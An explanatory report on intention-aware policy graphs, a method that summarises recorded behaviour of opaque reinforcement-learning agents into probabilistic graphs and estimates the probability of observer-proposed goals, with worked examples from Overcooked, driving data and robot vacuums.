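# Explaining the goals of opaque reinforcement-learning agents with intention-aware policy graphs

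## Opaque agents and questions about their purpose

Intention-aware policy graphs are a method for explaining the behaviour of an artificial agent that people can observe but whose internal workings they cannot inspect. An investigator records the agent at work and condenses the recordings into a graph of situations and actions, called a policy graph. Someone then proposes goals that the agent might have, and a calculation on the graph gives the probability that the agent will achieve each one. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) developed the method at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, and presented it in *Intention-aware policy graphs*. The method belongs to explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems intelligible to the people who use them or are responsible for them. The agents come mostly from reinforcement learning,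 and the method uses that field's vocabulary.

### States, actions and rewards

A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is always in some *state*, which includes its position, its battery level, and whether there is dirt beneath it. In each state it can take one of a few *actions*, such as driving forward, turning, or docking at its charger. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, so researchers write it as P(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The result of an action can also vary, since a wheel can slip on a rug. The *transition probability*, P(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the robot ends up in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

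Suppose that when the battery is low and the charger is straight ahead, the robot tries to dock 80% of the time, and 90% of those attempts succeed. The first figure describes the robot's policy, and the second describes the world. The probability that a successful docking comes next is their product, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Designers who use reinforcement learning choose a numerical signal, the *reward*, instead of writing the policy themselves. The reward might be one point for each patch of floor cleaned. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the robot collects more reward. The reward shapes the policy, but it need not describe what the finished robot pursues. A robot trained only in flats with the charger under a window may have learned to head for windows, and nobody would notice until the charger was moved.

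### Explaining an agent from outside

An agent is *opaque* when an outsider cannot inspect its program, internal state or reward, and can only observe its behaviour. One cause is secrecy. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that auditors depend on the goodwill of developers to publish their data, design principles and models. Another cause is complexity. A policy stored in a large neural network is a large set of numbers with no readable rule, so even the owner may understand it little better than an outsider does.

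Intention-aware policy graphs are a *post-hoc* and *model-agnostic* method. A post-hoc method explains a finished agent, whereas an intrinsic approach builds the agent to be readable from the beginning. A model-agnostic method works on any kind of agent because it requires no knowledge of the internals. Most existing techniques for agents are model-specific and need, for example, the reward function or the way the agent divides its task into parts. A technique that is both post-hoc and model-agnostic could help an auditor examine somebody else's product, but its only evidence is the agent's behaviour. Recorded behaviour does not include the agent's goals, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues assume that the *explainee*, the person or other system that asks for the explanation, already has some notion, possibly incomplete, of what the agent ought to be doing.

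### Two readings of "why did it do that?"

Suppose a vacuum cleaner stops in the middle of a dirty room and drives away. We can explain this by its cause, that the battery had fallen below some level, or by its purpose, that the vacuum cleaner went to recharge. Philosophers call an explanation by purpose *teleological*; the policy-graph literature also uses "telic". In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) treat "What for?" as a more specific version of "Why?" and observe that earlier work on policy graphs mostly answered with facts about the current state. A typical answer is that a robot moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part. This may be accurate, and a listener could use it to predict the next move, but it leaves out that the robot is making a delivery.

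Ordinary language hides the difference by using the word "because" for both. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) compares two sentences about a student called Anne: she studied all night because she wanted to do well, and she was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well. In the first sentence, the wish to do well is Anne's reason for choosing to study, while in the second it causes her nervousness, which she doesn't choose.

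The psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour distinguishes three kinds of explanation for intentional action:

- *Reasons* are the beliefs and desires on the grounds of which somebody decided to act. A woman wanted to get into better shape, believed that running would do it, and so went running. Whoever offers such an explanation assumes that she was aware of her reasons and that the action follows from them by a practical logic.
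- A *causal history of reasons* cites what lay behind the reasons: character, upbringing, culture, the immediate setting. To say that Kim did not vote because she is lazy is not to suggest that Kim reasoned from her own laziness to staying at home.
- *Enabling factors* account for the success of an action whose point is already clear. The runner finished the marathon because she had trained all winter.

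When Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues apply the scheme to a trained agent, they classify the reward function as causal history. The reward helps to explain how the agent came to have whatever aims it has, but an explanation by reasons would have to cite the aims themselves.

Reasons are by far the most common of the three, making up about three-quarters of cases according to work by Malle that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite. However, the proportion depends on whether people are explaining their own behaviour or someone else's. In the first of six studies by Malle and colleagues, 139 students recalled a time they had tried to explain each. They gave an average of 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories for their own intentional actions, but 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories for other people's. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that this study produced unusually many causal histories. In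 the second and third studies, people explaining someone else's behaviour gave at least twice as many reasons as causal histories, though still fewer reasons than people explaining their own.

Observers in the first study also cited desires more than twice as often as beliefs (0.74 against 0.32), while people explaining themselves cited beliefs more often than desires (0.90 against 0.56). Malle and colleagues suggest that a desire is easier to guess from general social rules and visible movement, whereas beliefs tend to be idiosyncratic. Someone watching an opaque agent is always an observer, so the desires they propose are the kind of reason observers find easiest to supply, but may not be accurate.

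### Purpose in cars and in triangles

Malle's evidence concerns how people explain other people. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked whether people explain machines the same way. They animated 14 traffic scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, with one car in blue. In a first study, 54 people watched seven scenes each, learned the blue car's destination, and answered four prompts in their own words. One prompt asked only for a description. The others asked why the car took these actions rather than different ones to reach its goal (teleological), how the scene influenced it (mechanistic), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (counterfactual). Half of the participants read about a "self-driving car" and half about a "car". In a second study, 382 other people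 each rated 13 explanations of a single scene. Excluding the pure descriptions, there were 986 explanations, each rated independently by five to seven people.

Of 361 answers to the descriptive prompt, which did not ask about purpose, 138 (38%) contained purposive wording, for example that the car waited for pedestrians to cross. The count is rough because it relies on a list of phrases that includes "have to" and "need to". Raters scored the explanations for satisfaction, completeness and detail, and the average of these scores was the measure of quality. Answers to the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, by nearly equal margins (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10), so asking for purposes produced no better explanations than asking for influences. Regardless of the prompt, the more an explanation seemed to raters to concern the car's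 goals, desires or intentions, the higher they rated its quality and their trust in it. No other feature predicted either rating as well.

Whether the writer had a self-driving car or an ordinary one in mind made no detectable difference to the ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have no qualms about ascribing beliefs and desires to autonomous vehicles. The design supports this conclusion for the people who wrote the explanations, but less so for those who rated them, because the rating questions always called the blue car self-driving. A more important limit for this report is that the study measured which explanations people like. The raters had no access to any decision process in the blue car, so a false explanation of why it stopped at the crossing could have satisfied them.

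People's liking for such explanations is weak evidence for them, because people readily see intentions where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric shapes. Macmillan's textbook chapter *4.2 Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World* recounts that viewers tended to describe the film in terms of causes and intentions, saying for example that the larger triangle chased the smaller one out of the room. Since observers can see a purpose in shapes that have none, the fact that they see one in a trained agent, or even agree about what it is, cannot settle whether the agent has it.

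Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge the danger. They note that not every agent need have explicit intentions, and that someone who has seen only a few episodes is likely to overgeneralise. They therefore treat the attributed goal as a hypothesis and state it precisely enough that recorded behaviour could count against it. For example, "It went off to recharge" becomes the claim that, over many runs, when the vacuum cleaner leaves a dirty room with a low battery, it usually reaches the charger and docks. If it often parks beside the charger and stays there instead, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

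### The kitchen where the method was tried

The main test bed is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to study how well artificial agents cooperate with people. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Interactions include picking up an onion and filling a pot. Three onions go into a pot and cook for 20 time steps, after which a cook scoops the soup into a dish and carries it to the serving area. Only deliveries earn a reward, and both cooks receive 20 for each one, no matter who made it. The next state depends on both cooks' actions, so from one cook's point of view, the other is part of the world's transition probabilities.

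Three of the kitchens matter most here. *Simple* is a cramped room with a single pot, where the cooks easily get in each other's way. In *Random 0*, a counter separates the cooks. The left-hand cook has the onions and dishes, and the right-hand cook has the pots and the serving area, so they can make soup only if the left-hand cook passes things over the counter. The cooks are also separated in *Unident_s*, but each side has everything it needs, at different distances, and the pair does best if the left-hand cook serves and the right-hand one cooks.

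Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues studied three pairings, with fresh training for each kitchen. In the first, both cooks learned from scratch with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the second, one cook imitates people and the other is a PPO agent that learned to work alongside it. This method comes from Carroll and colleagues, who recorded pairs of humans playing, fitted a model that predicts a human's next action from the state, and then trained a partner in a kitchen where that model controlled the other cook. The third pairing is a baseline in which an agent that acts at random replaces one member of the PPO pair. The Barcelona papers give each of its actions a probability of 20%, although six equally likely actions would each have a probability of about 17%. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain that training stopped short of an optimal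 policy, so even the better agents sometimes behave erratically.

Average scores over 500 episodes, with standard deviations in brackets, were as follows.

| Kitchen | PPO pair | Human-like cook and trained partner | Random cook and PPO partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 387.9 (25.3) | 251.3 (31.6) | 21.6 (16.7) |
| Random 0 | 395.0 (54.4) | 108.0 (46.5) | 7.6 (6.0) |
| Unident_s | 757.7 (53.0) | 102.1 (28.1) | 4.3 (7.3) |

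A shared score is a poor guide to what either cook is doing. In Unident_s, the pair scored 102 points compared with the baseline's 4, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that the human-like cook had done all the work while its trained partner behaved at random. To learn anything about that partner, an investigator has to look at what it does in particular states.

Even then, the agent's behavior is hard to interpret. A cook that carries an onion to the pot gets no reward for doing so, because only deliveries are rewarded, but anyone who knows the recipe will say that it intends to make soup. Records of many episodes can show how reliably the onion ends up in the pot. If every charger stands under a window, records could also show the vacuum cleaner that heads for windows reaching a charger just as reliably, and an observer would conclude that it wants to recharge. This leaves open whether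 a goal identified by a method of this kind is the agent's own or the observer's assumption.

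## Policy graphs: a policy summarised from recorded behaviour

Each node of a policy graph is a simplified state, such as "battery low, charger ahead". Each arrow is labelled with an action and the probability that an agent in the state where the arrow starts takes that action and ends up in the state where the arrow points. The probabilities on the arrows leaving a node add up to 1. The graph therefore describes both the agent's policy and how its surroundings respond.

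### Building a graph from counts

The investigator first records many runs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend keeping the recordings in as much detail as storage allows, because later questions may require a different simplification. A function called a *discretiser* then turns each raw state into a short list of readable facts, or *predicates*. A vacuum cleaner's raw state might include a battery level of 11.3% and a position in centimetres, which the discretiser reduces to "battery low" and "charger ahead". All raw states with the same list become a single node.

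The rest is counting. Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 steps, and at 50 of them the robot is in the state s, "battery low, charger ahead". It tries to dock 40 times and succeeds in 36 of them. The other 10 times it turns away. Then:

- P(s) = 50/1,000 = 0.05, the share of time the robot spends in this state.
- P(dock | s) = 40/50 = 0.8, an estimate of its policy.
- P(docked | s, dock) = 36/40 = 0.9, an estimate of how the world responds.

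The arrow from s to "docked" is labelled with the product, 0.72, which is also 36/50. Anyone who doubts a number can check the recorded moments behind it, a property that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call epistemic traceability. But small counts give poor estimates. If a state occurs twice, the estimated probability of an action there can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critical moments that most need explaining are often rare.

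### Choosing the predicates

Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024) wrote ten predicates for *Overcooked* in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*.

| Predicate | Possible values |
|---|---|
| held, held_partner | onion, tomato, dish, soup or nothing |
| pot_state | empty, waiting for onions, cooking or finished |
| onion_pos, tomato_pos, dish_pos, pot_pos, service_pos, soup_pos | the next action on the quickest way to the item: up, down, left, right, interact or stay |
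| partner_zone | one of eight compass directions |

In one node of the policy graph, a cook is holding a dish and facing the onion supply, with a finished soup to its right. It moves right with a probability of 80%, and four predicates change: the onions and the pot are now to its left, the soup is above it, and its partner is to the south-west instead of the south. With a probability of 20%, it tries to pick up an onion, but its hands are full, so nothing happens and the arrow loops back to the same node.

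The position predicates record the first move of the quickest route to an onion, not the onion's location. This keeps the nodes readable, and a cook that heads for the pot looks consistent wherever in the kitchen it starts. It also builds in the investigator's view of what matters, so the predicates would not clearly show that a cook had learned to favour one particular tile.

Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each, using eleven predicates. They consider it essential to choose predicates that fit the goals under test. This is sensible, because nobody can test a goal that the nodes cannot represent, but it means that the hypotheses influence the evidence. One predicate is the turn the car intends to make at the next intersection, so the nodes already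 contain part of what the graph is supposed to reveal.

The number of possible states also grows quickly as predicates are added. With one pot, the ten predicates for *Overcooked* allow 5 × 5 × 4 × 6⁶ × 8 = 37,324,800 combinations of values. Domènech i Vila and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes of 400 steps, or 600,000 steps, which could cover less than 2% of the combinations even if no state recurred. Many combinations are impossible in practice, but a cook can still reach states that the graph lacks.

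Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore want few enough states that a new observation usually matches a known one. They also want descriptions that the explainee can read and that can express the goals to be tested. These aims conflict because each added predicate divides the same recordings among more nodes. To partly address this, they define a distance between states, so that a similar state can replace a missing one. The simplest such distance is the number of predicates that differ.

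### From questions to decision trees

The approach began with people who work beside robots. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, observed that even someone who can read a robot's control code may learn little from it about the robot's behaviour. Their system summarised a controller's policy and answered questions about it, whether the controller used hand-written conditions or reinforcement learning. Domènech i Vila and colleagues adapted its algorithms to answer three questions:

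- *What will you do in these conditions?* The algorithm takes all the nodes that meet the conditions and averages their action probabilities, weighting each node by P(s).
- *When do you perform action a?* It lists the nodes in which a is the most likely action.
- *Why did you not perform action a here?* It looks for similar nodes in which a is the most likely action, and reports which predicates differ.

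In one example, a cook carrying a dish went left, and the user asked why it had not gone up. The algorithm returned a similar state in which the cook goes up and the nearest soup is above it. A reader can infer that the cook was heading for soup, but the output does not state this purpose. Domènech i Vila and colleagues concede that the output is "arguably not an explanation" but only material for one.

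Later researchers tried to find the nodes automatically. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, grouped states in which the agent behaves alike and described its movement between groups as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, developed this into a system called CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries).

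CAPS starts from fewer than 500 recorded time steps. Liu and colleagues mix these with artificial data points spread evenly over the whole range, then train a decision tree to tell the real points from the artificial ones. The tree isolates regions where real data are dense, and each region becomes a node. Cutting the tree back gives fewer, larger nodes. An optimiser chooses how far to cut by minimising the sum of the error in the graph's estimates of future reward, the average uncertainty about the agent's action, and a penalty for each node.

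CAPS then labels each node using predicates supplied by users. A label includes a predicate if it holds in more than a set share of the node's states. Hayes and Shah had required it to hold in all of them, so a single exception could exclude it. For one node in Cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, their method produced no description, while CAPS produced a full sentence.

Liu and colleagues tested the graphs on 163 online workers using Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Participants saw a picture of the car and had to identify the matching node and the agent's next action. Of the 46 people with a CAPS graph, 70% got both right, compared with 3% of those with a graph by Topin and Veloso's method and 16% of those with a graph by a third method. Only the CAPS graphs had labels in words, which may account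 for much of the difference. This test measured how well people read a graph. To measure how accurately a graph describes the agent, Liu and colleagues counted how often the graph's action matched the agent's over about 2,000 steps. CAPS did at least as well as the other two methods in four of five tasks.

However, CAPS uses the agent's own estimate of future reward and its policy's probabilities, which someone observing an opaque agent doesn't have. The Barcelona researchers kept using hand-written predicates, which require only recordings of the agent's behaviour.

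### Letting the graph play the game

A policy graph contains a probability for every action in every recorded state, so it can control an agent, called a *surrogate agent*. The surrogate looks up its current state and picks an action using that state's probabilities. If the graph lacks that state, the surrogate uses a recorded state that differs by one predicate, or acts at random if there is none. Domènech i Vila and colleagues reason that if the surrogate performs like the original agent, the graph has probably captured the decisions that matter.

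They cite their group's earlier test on Cartpole. The original agent kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65% of runs and the surrogate in 78.16%, while an agent that acted at random never did. But the rank correlation between the original's and the surrogate's average cart movements was only 0.26, and for the movements of the pole it was 0.55. Agents with similar success rates can therefore differ considerably in behaviour.

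Domènech i Vila and colleagues compared *greedy* surrogates, which always take the most likely action, with *stochastic* ones, which sample from the probabilities, over 500 test episodes in *Overcooked*. The greedy surrogates consistently scored higher than the original agents in the Simple and Unident_s kitchens. In Random 1, a kitchen with narrow corridors, the greedy surrogates failed, while the stochastic ones scored almost as well as the originals. The researchers recommend stochastic graphs for explanation because a greedy surrogate can lose essential parts of the original agent's behaviour or tidy it up, which may improve play but makes the surrogate a less accurate description of the agent.

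Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues express the comparison as a *reward loss*:

ΔR = (average total reward with the original agent) − (average total reward with the surrogate)

A value near zero suggests a good graph. A negative value means that the surrogate did better than the original agent, in which case the graph may have captured a different policy. The check also requires an environment in which to run the surrogate and a way to score its performance, so an investigator who has only recordings of driving cannot use it.

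### Entropy, and a traffic light that defeats it

The other check needs nothing but the graph. *Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain the next step remains when the current node is known. It is zero if a single outcome is certain and one bit if two are equally likely. The entropy of a node is

H(s) = −Σ P(s′, a | s) log₂ P(s′, a | s),

summed over all the arrows that leave it. This splits exactly into two parts, H(s) = H_a(s) + H_w(s):

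- Action entropy, H_a(s) = −Σ_a P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s), is the uncertainty about what the agent will do.
- World entropy, H_w(s) = −Σ_a P(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ P(s′ | s, a), is the uncertainty about what will happen as a result.

When the vacuum cleaner is near its charger, it tries to dock 80% of the time and turns away 20% of the time, which gives an action entropy of 0.72 bits. One docking attempt in ten fails, which adds a world entropy of 0.38 bits if turning away always has the same result. For a whole graph, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues average these entropies over the nodes, weighting each node by P(s). Adding predicates usually lowers action entropy, because the nodes separate situations in which the agent acts differently, but it tends to raise world entropy, because there are more nodes the agent can end up in.

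The random cook appears to choose among six actions, not the five implied by the stated 20% for each. Five equally likely actions would give an entropy of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and six would give 2.58. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report entropies between 2.54 and 2.58, so the 20% is probably a mistake.

Low entropy does not guarantee a good graph, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues constructed an example to show why. At each step, an agent sees a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%, whatever the agent does. It can move up, down, left or right. Moving up on green earns a reward, moving up on red incurs a penalty, and nothing else affects the reward. The agent follows an optimal policy in which it always moves up on green and left on yellow, and on red moves left, right or down with equal probability.

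We can compare two graphs with two nodes each. The *green graph* has one node for green and one for red and yellow together. The *red graph* has one node for red and one for yellow and green together. Their action entropies are as follows.

- In the green graph, the green node has no uncertainty. In the merged node, the agent moves left 68.4% of the time and down or right 15.8% each, which gives 1.22 bits. The agent is there 95% of the time, so the average is 1.15 bits.
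- In the red graph, three equally likely actions give 1.58 bits in the red node, which contributes 0.45 × 1.58 = 0.71. In the merged node, the agent moves left 90.9% of the time and up 9.1%, which gives 0.44 bits and contributes 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24. The total is 0.95 bits.

The red graph is better by this measure, but its surrogate moves up on green only one time in eleven and so loses ten-elevenths of the reward, while the green graph's surrogate earns all of it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report 0.89 and 0.71 bits instead of 1.15 and 0.95. Their values rank the graphs the same way, and their 0.71 equals the contribution of the red node alone.

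Some variants of the measure do favour the green graph. An unweighted average over nodes, which Liu and colleagues use, gives 0.61 bits for the green graph and 1.01 for the red one. Adding world entropy gives 1.44 and 1.95, but only because an agent in the green graph is nearly always in the same node. Neither variant accounts for which decisions have consequences, and neither does the CAPS rule for marking critical states, which selects the 10% of nodes with the lowest action entropy. That rule could easily miss the red light, where the agent is indifferent between three moves and the important fact is that it avoids the fourth.

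### The two checks in a divided kitchen

The same failure occurs in real results. For Random 0, the kitchen where one cook has to pass things over the counter, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built four graphs of the cook trained with a human-like partner, each from a different set of predicates. That pair averaged 107.99 points. The simplest set covers what the cook holds, the state of the pots and the routes to items. The other three add what the partner holds, where the partner is, or both.

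| Predicates | Action entropy | World entropy | Total | Surrogate's score minus original's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.70 | 0.48 | 2.17 | −107.99 |
| Basic + partner's item | 1.57 | 0.68 | 2.25 | −107.99 |
| Basic + partner's position | 1.65 | 0.79 | 2.44 | +0.61 |
| Basic + both | 1.49 | 0.91 | 2.40 | +8.61 |

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues label the last column ΔR, but its signs are the reverse of what their formula gives. By the formula, −107.99 would mean that the surrogate had exactly doubled the original's score with two different graphs. It probably scored nothing with either. Once the predicates include the partner's position, the surrogate does as well as the original or slightly better.

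Total entropy is lowest for the basic graph, whose surrogate never delivers a soup. Choosing by action entropy alone is little better, since it ranks the useless graph with the partner's item above the working graph with the partner's position. An investigator who had only recordings and relied on entropy could easily have chosen a graph that omits something the cook's success depends on.

Reward loss has its own weakness in games with a shared score, where it can be small even if the graph describes the agent poorly. In Unident_s, the human-like cook does all the work, so replacing its trained partner with a surrogate lowers the pair's score of 102 by only 11 to 14 points, whichever predicates the graph uses. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the partner's behaviour random, but its action entropy is between 1.74 and 1.86 bits, well below the 2.58 bits of a cook that chooses at random, so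 it has some regular habits, even if they earn nothing.

For a cook from the pair that learned from scratch, the losses are small in every kitchen, at 1% to 5% of the score in Simple, 3% to 5% in Random 0 and 1% in Unident_s. These results call for some caution. Every loss is a whole-number percentage of the original score, which suggests that someone rounded the figures before converting them to points. The Random 0 result also conflicts with the earlier paper, in which Domènech i Vila and colleagues report that surrogates need the partner's position to do well there. In the later results, the basic graph loses only 5%. The original scores in the two papers are identical, so the agents appear to be the same, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

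### Paths that no run took

The probability that an agent follows a particular path through the graph over several steps is the product of the probabilities along that path. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues state that this calculation assumes the *Markov property*, which means that, given the current state, the probabilities of actions and results do not depend on earlier states. Even if the property holds for the raw states, it can fail for the nodes, because a discretiser may merge states that lead to different futures.

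Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner always crosses the hallway, then goes to the kitchen if it started in the bedroom with a full battery, or to the charger if it started in the study with a low battery. If the predicates record only the room, and both kinds of run are equally common, the hallway node leads to the kitchen and the charger with a probability of 50% each. The graph therefore gives a robot that started in the bedroom a 50% chance of going from the hallway to the charger, although no recorded run from the bedroom did so. A predicate for battery level would remove the error, but the investigator has to know that it is missing.

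One example is in the *Overcooked* predicates, which give soup the same value, "cooking", for all 20 time steps it takes to cook. If a cook stands still and waits, one step in 20 leads from "cooking" to "finished", so the graph assigns that change a probability of 5% at every step. In the graph, the soup therefore has a 5% chance of being ready after one step and a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of still not being ready after 20, though neither can happen in the game.

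The driving data does not include the colour of traffic lights. The predicate used by Montese and colleagues records only that a light faces the car, so a car that brakes for red and a car that drives through on green can fall into the same node. The graph then shows a car that stops at lights only some of the time. Because Montese and colleagues treat every light as red when they define the goal of stopping, a car that correctly drives through on green looks like one that failed to stop.

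Merging affects any goal inferred from the graph, because the intention values that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate are sums over paths like these. An agent with memory causes the same problem even when the current state is described perfectly, because its next action also depends on earlier events.

### Actions that no run contains

A graph also contains no information about states and actions outside the recordings. In one Random 0 run, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues saw the trained cook stand by the serving area with soup in its hands and an onion on the counter in front of it, alternately turning and trying to interact with the onion. The graph could not explain this behaviour because that state was not in it, although this is the sort of behaviour someone would ask about.

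Missing actions are harder to notice. If an agent never takes action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is undefined because the count in its denominator is zero. A well-trained agent may take the same action every time it is in a given state, leaving the investigator with no record of the alternatives. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that a question such as "Why did you not turn left?" requires a causal model of the world beyond what the statistics provide. They suggest making the agent try the missing action more often, but an outside auditor may not have the necessary control over the agent. With recordings alone, an investigator can estimate how often a robot that turns right reaches its charger, but cannot tell whether turning left would have worked as well.

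## Desires and intentions as probabilities

A policy graph describes what an agent tends to do next, but it contains no goals. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add goals proposed by the person receiving the explanation, which they call *desires*. The probability that the agent will fulfil a desire is its *intention value*. These are technical terms and don't imply that the agent wants anything.

### Writing down a desire

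A desire d is a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a set of nodes and a_d is an action. The agent fulfils the desire when it performs a_d in any node of S_d. For a vacuum cleaner's desire to recharge, S_d could contain every node where the battery is low and the charger is ahead, and a_d would be docking.

For *Overcooked*, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues proposed three desires, in all of which a_d is the interact action:

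- *Start cooking*: the cook is holding an onion and facing an empty pot.
- *Cook*: the cook is holding an onion and facing a pot that already has one or two onions in it.
- *Serve*: the cook is holding soup and facing the serving area.

A kitchen with two pots has a separate "start cooking" and "cook" desire for each pot, which brings the total to five desires. The distinction between an empty pot and a part-filled one matters because soup takes time to cook, so a cook does better to fill one pot and then fill the other while the first cooks. Only deliveries earn a reward, so the "start cooking" and "cook" desires come from the observers' knowledge of the recipe.

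Under this definition, an agent fulfills a desire by taking the action, whatever the result. The vacuum cleaner in the earlier example therefore fulfilled a desire to dock 80% of the time, although it reached the charger only 72% of the time. This difference doesn't arise in *Overcooked*, because a cook that interacts with the serving area while holding soup delivers it.

Montese and colleagues replace the single action with a set of actions, A_d, since a driver can respond correctly in several ways. For the desire to let pedestrians cross, S_d contains the states in which the car is moving near a crosswalk with someone ahead, and A_d contains braking and stopping. They also define desires that a car should not have, such as ignoring a stop sign, so that an auditor can look for them.

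The explainee always has to supply the desires. A program could search for them instead, for example by finding states where the agent's action is unusually predictable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that such a search may pick up spurious correlations, and that the explainee would still have to work out why anyone would want the result. People already understand the goals they propose themselves, but the method can then test only goals that somebody has thought of.

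Two quantities come straight from the graph and give a first test of a desire:

- P(s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(s), summed over S_d, is how often the agent has an opportunity to fulfil the desire.
- P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(a_d | s) P(s) / P(s ∈ S_d), with the sum again over S_d, is how often it takes the opportunity.

If S_d contains only the node "battery low, charger ahead", the vacuum cleaner has an opportunity 5% of the time and takes 80% of its opportunities. The explainee learns nothing from this about the other 95% of the time, which includes the robot's journey to the charger. Opportunities are rare in *Overcooked* too, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues extended the calculation back to earlier states.

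### From a desire to an intention value

The intention value I_d(s) is the probability that an agent now in state s will go on to fulfil d. It adds up every way in which this could happen:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum runs over all paths that start at s and end in S_d, and P(path) is the product of the probabilities along the path. A path may pass through S_d earlier, provided that the agent took an action other than a_d there, because performing a_d would already have fulfilled the desire.

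Suppose a delivery robot starts at A, passes through B and has to drop a parcel at door D. Wherever it is, it may go to charge instead, which ends the run.

| Robot is at | Action | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | forward | 0.8 | B |
| A | charge | 0.2 | run ends |
| B | forward | 0.9 | D with probability 0.8, back to A with probability 0.2 |
| B | charge | 0.1 | run ends |
| D | drop the parcel | 0.95 | desire fulfilled |
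| D | charge | 0.05 | run ends |

The desire to deliver is ⟨{D}, drop⟩. There are infinitely many paths, because the robot can go back and forth between A and B any number of times, but three equations cover them all:

- I(D) = 0.95
- I(B) = 0.9 × (0.8 × I(D) + 0.2 × I(A)) = 0.684 + 0.18 × I(A)
- I(A) = 0.8 × I(B)

Substituting the last equation into the one for B gives I(B) = 0.684 + 0.144 × I(B), so I(B) = 0.684/0.856 ≈ 0.799 and I(A) ≈ 0.639. Runs that go straight to the door contribute 0.684 of the value at B, and runs in which the robot falls back to A and tries again contribute the remaining 0.115.

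### Working backwards from the goal

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do not solve equations. Their algorithm starts at the goal and passes probability back along the arrows:

1. Set I_d(s) to 0 for every node.
2. For each node in S_d, add P(a_d | s) to its value. This amount is the first *increment*.
3. Find every parent of the node, meaning every node with an arrow leading to it. Multiply the increment by the probability of moving from the parent to the node. If the parent is itself in S_d, count only moves made by actions other than a_d.
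4. If the product is greater than a small number ε, usually 0.0001, add it to the parent's value and repeat step 3 from the parent. Otherwise, abandon that path.

For the parcel robot, D starts with 0.95. B receives 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.684, and A receives 0.8 × 0.684 = 0.547. Because the robot can also fall back from B to A, B receives a further 0.18 × 0.547 = 0.098, and so on. Each round trip between A and B multiplies the increment by 0.144. After A and B have each received five increments, the next one for B would be 0.00004, so the algorithm stops. The totals are 0.79902 for B and 0.63921 for A, compared with exact values of 0.79907 and 0.63925.

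The rule about a_d in step 3 prevents double counting. Suppose the robot received a new parcel at A after each delivery. Without the rule, the algorithm would pass probability back through the delivery and also count later deliveries. The result at A would be 1.77, which is the average number of parcels the robot delivers before it charges, not a probability. With the rule, the value at A is still 0.639. The formula in the 2025 paper by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues omits this rule, but the algorithm printed beside the formula includes it.

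### The commitment threshold

A probability of 0.1 is hard to use in an explanation, and people easily overestimate small chances. The explainee therefore chooses a *commitment threshold*, C, greater than 0 and at most 1. If I_d(s) is at least C, the explainee credits the agent with an intention to fulfil d in state s. The method ignores lower values when it generates explanations. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the threshold as the explainee's scepticism. Despite its name, it does not measure the agent's commitment.

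With a threshold of C = 0.7, the parcel robot counts as intending to deliver when it is at B or D, but not when it is at A, even though it usually drives on from there. With C = 0.6, it counts as intending to deliver in all three places. A lower threshold gives the explainee an answer more often, but more of the attributed intentions will go unfulfilled.

With a threshold, an agent can also intend a necessary step without intending the goal it leads to, because the step is always at least as likely as the goal. The desire to drive forward at B, ⟨{B}, forward⟩, has a value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 at A. With C = 0.7, the robot at A therefore intends to drive forward at B but does not intend to deliver the parcel, which is the only obvious reason for driving that way.

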